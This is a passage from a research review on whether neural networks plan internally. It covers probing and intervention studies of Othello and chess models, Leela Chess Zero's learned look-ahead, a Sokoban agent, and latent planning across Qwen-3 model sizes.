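The models that researchers have probed therefore encode nearly the whole board, but probably because of how they were trained rather than because they plan. The objection is stronger for a model trained only to choose winning moves, because it gets no reward for predicting anything else.

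### What planning needs beyond a state

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. An encoded board does not meet any of these conditions by itself. Edits to the encoded board show that a model's move depends on the current position, but this is also true of a model that only looks up which moves are legal.

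Bush and colleagues looked for all three in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes had only 160 parameters each and did far better than probes that took the puzzle itself as input. Together, the predictions for all squares trace routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the decoded plan starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and then changes to a longer one, which suggests the network evaluates its plans. Changing the encoded plan also changed what the agent did.

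In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

Training a model on random games, as was done for the best-studied version of Othello-GPT, does not reward planning. All legal moves are equally likely in such games, whatever they lead to, so forming or evaluating a plan cannot improve the model's predictions.

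In games between people, the players look ahead, so a model might predict their moves better by doing the same. The chess models trained on Lichess games could therefore have learned some look-ahead, but probing or editing their representation of the current board cannot detect it. Yuan and Søgaard had their Othello models produce two consecutive moves, but this does not require planning. A model that generates moves in sequence has its first move as input when it chooses the second, so it only has to keep track of the game.

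### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a chess network looks ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move.

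Unlike the models trained on game records, Leela receives the board as input. Each of the 64 squares has its own vector, which the network updates at each layer. The input labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's, so Leela's designers supplied the relative encoding that Othello-GPT learned.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker Leela network does not. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate, which is the third move counting both players. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

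They tested this by running Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which a different move is best, then copying the vector for one square from the altered run into the original one. They also cut individual links in the attention heads and trained a probe to predict the third move. The table gives their main results, with effects measured as falls in the log odds of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%, and a fall of 1.88 lowers it to 13%.

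| Test | Result for the third move | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vector of one square in layer 10 | average fall of 1.88 for the destination of the third move | 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 other squares |
| Cut one attention link between the destinations of the first and third moves | fall of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | much smaller effect from cutting the other 4,095 links in that head |
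| Stop heads that follow the piece's way of moving from reading the third move's destination | fall of at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | little effect with heads for other pieces, or with a random square |
| Predict the third move with a probe | 92% correct | 15% on an untrained network |

The 61 other squares in the first row do not include the altered square or the destination of the first move, both of which also have large effects, as expected.

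The second row concerns a single head, L12H12, which carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues designed their probe to resemble it. With h for a square's vector and t₁ for the destination of the first move, the probe scores every square y as a possible destination of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c

U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and c is a constant. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from.

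The probe's 92% is the weakest evidence of look-ahead among the four results. It is already true in the present position that a rook on h4 would give mate if the h-pawn were gone, so a probe might guess the third move from a network that detects many such threats without looking ahead. The third row is harder to explain this way. Leela has heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and blocking the rook heads at h4 removes information about what a rook there would attack. The rook is still on d4, so the network seems to compute the consequences of a move not yet played.

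These results hold for difficult puzzles that Leela gets right, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, as a search program does. They also do not describe the complete algorithm, which *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also points out.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

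*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. The knight sacrifice above belongs to type 112, because the first two moves end on g6 and the third ends on another square. In type 123, all three moves end on different squares.

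Head L12H12 matters most in puzzles of type 112, while in types 122 and 123 no single head has a strong effect. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves end on the same square, compared with 47% before they selected the difficult puzzles. Their averages therefore mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices that the opponent immediately captures.

Replacing the vector for the fifth move's destination affects the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes predict the seventh move poorly, though better than on an untrained network, so it seems to be near the limit of how far ahead Leela looks. L12H12 also carries information from later moves when the same pattern of destinations appears further along the line, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate one for each.

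Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives roughly equal probability to two good lines. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. Both lines therefore influence the choice, but this does not show that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so making one line less likely automatically makes the others more likely.

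A study of a wider Leela network suggests that it scores moves largely separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation into features, each of which responds to something specific, such as a rook's threat to give check. The 100 features that matter most for each of the network's two highest-scoring moves overlapped by only 7% on average. In positions where the network scored one move much higher than the other, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only 2%. A network that scores moves separately can still choose the better line, because it only has to give that line's first move the higher score.

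Cruz concludes that the results cannot settle whether Leela plans or only matches sophisticated patterns. Leela seems to meet some of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. It represents future moves, seems to compute some of their consequences, and uses them to choose its next move. The evidence that it evaluates and revises whole plans is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban agent.

### Correct look-ahead, wrong move

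A planning circuit can also find the right answer without determining the network's final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and put its size at about 95 million parameters. They read a move from every layer by removing the contributions of all later layers and applying the network's usual output stage. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead on them.

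Leela's look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. But the final layers replaced the solution, usually with a quiet move, even though 87% of the forgotten puzzles call for a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela has learned a general preference for safe play that overrides what the look-ahead finds.

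To test this, they added a "safety vector" near the end of the network that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the vector raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, and random vectors did not have a comparable effect.

The 71.7% probably overstates how often the vector led Leela to play a solution it had already computed. With the vector, Leela also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect comes from making Leela's play bolder, which helps in puzzles. But the results show that Leela can represent a winning line, use it in its computation, and still play something else. A larger model with the same planning circuit would not necessarily act on its plans.

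### Two halves in different models

Leela shows look-ahead, but it doesn't have to infer the board. The Othello and chess models trained on game records do infer the board, but nobody has demonstrated look-ahead in them. Jenner and colleagues therefore call the work on board tracking "orthogonal" to their own. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on different models for its evidence, Othello-GPT for an inner board and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, for planning.

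The two kinds of chess model also store the board differently. In Leela, each square has its own vector, so an attention head can carry information from h4 to g6. In a model that reads game records, attention connects moves or characters, and a single vector holds the whole board, so there is no attention link between h4 and g6 for an experiment to cut. That model would have to combine information about the two squares in its MLP blocks or across several positions in the game. Even if both models described the board with the same variables, Leela's look-ahead circuit could not appear in the second model in the same form.

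The image model of Razlighi and colleagues comes closer to combining the two halves. It sees only a picture, so it must recognise the pieces and learn how they move. Trained on up to three million puzzles, it found the best move in 56.0% of new ones, compared with 18.6% for copying the move from the most similar training position. On puzzles that involve a sacrifice, whose benefit appears only later, the figures were 46.3% and 16.4%. These scores suggest some look-ahead, but they do not show that the model represents future moves internally. The picture also shows the complete position, so the model never has to track a game, which is the hard part of inferring a board from a list of moves.

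Evidence that look-ahead recurs across sizes is just as limited. Lin and colleagues studied a network with 15 layers, like the one in the earlier studies, but with a width of 1,024 instead of 768. In a position that appears to be the same knight sacrifice on g6, they found features for the rook's attack from h4 that influence the choice of the knight move. This result is expected if look-ahead recurs, but it comes from one position and two closely related networks. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in six Leela networks with widths from 256 to 768, but tested only one of them for look-ahead.

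Jenner and colleagues left out every puzzle that the smaller Leela network solved, so their puzzle set can't be used to test whether smaller networks look ahead. The smaller Leela network may not look ahead at all, or it may use the same mechanism as the larger one but less reliably. A fair comparison would use puzzles that both networks solve and that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

Suitable models already exist. For *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters to predict human moves from the board. They match the move played in 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of positions, respectively. Each square has its own vector, as in Leela, so researchers could apply the same tests. Shen and colleagues' series of models, which read game records, runs from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Researchers could first check that each model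 encodes the board, then edit the directions for the third move's destination and see whether the first move changes.

### Planning and size in language models

The closest comparison of planning across model sizes comes from language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word and influences the words before it. For example, if a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has planned "accountant", it should first write "an".

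| Parameters | Correct use of "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never, since they always predict "a" | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | improves smoothly with size | far more active in correct answers than in wrong ones |
| 14 billion | more than 80% of cases | many active in both |

When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the models used "an" correctly much more often. The mechanism therefore seems to exist before it works reliably. It also has a short range, because "an" comes directly before the planned word. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to fit it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports a similar trend from earlier work, in which small models carried little information about the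 words they would produce later and larger models carried a modest amount.

These results make it less likely that researchers can find planning circuits in small models first. They would have found almost none of the mechanism in the smallest Qwen-3 models, even though these have at least six times as many parameters as any of the probed models trained only on game records. But the training task matters as well as size. The Sokoban agent has just three recurrent layers with 32 channels each, and it plans because its puzzles reward planning. Small networks trained on tasks that reward planning are a more promising place to look than small language models or models trained on random games.

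### Gradual changes and sudden jumps

Board accuracy improves fairly steadily with size in the few model series that exist, which cover 3 to 50 million parameters. This trend is almost no evidence about whether planning ability could jump. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the model predicts 20 positions in a row correctly, and its errors are independent. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, the plan succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. A modest improvement in tracking the board could therefore improve planning a lot, provided the model already has a planner.

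The Qwen-3 results show what might lie behind a sudden jump in ability. The models reliably write "an" only from 14 billion parameters, but the features behind this ability are already there at 4 billion. The forgotten puzzles suggest another way a jump might happen, since a small change near the end of Leela's network was enough to make it play many solutions that it had represented but not chosen. In both cases, tests of the model's internal computation gave information that its answers did not.

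Board probes cannot give this kind of warning because they measure how well a model encodes the current position, not how the model uses it. To get such a warning, researchers would have to test for a planning circuit in models of many sizes with the same training, including sizes on both sides of a jump in performance. None of the existing board series includes such a test.
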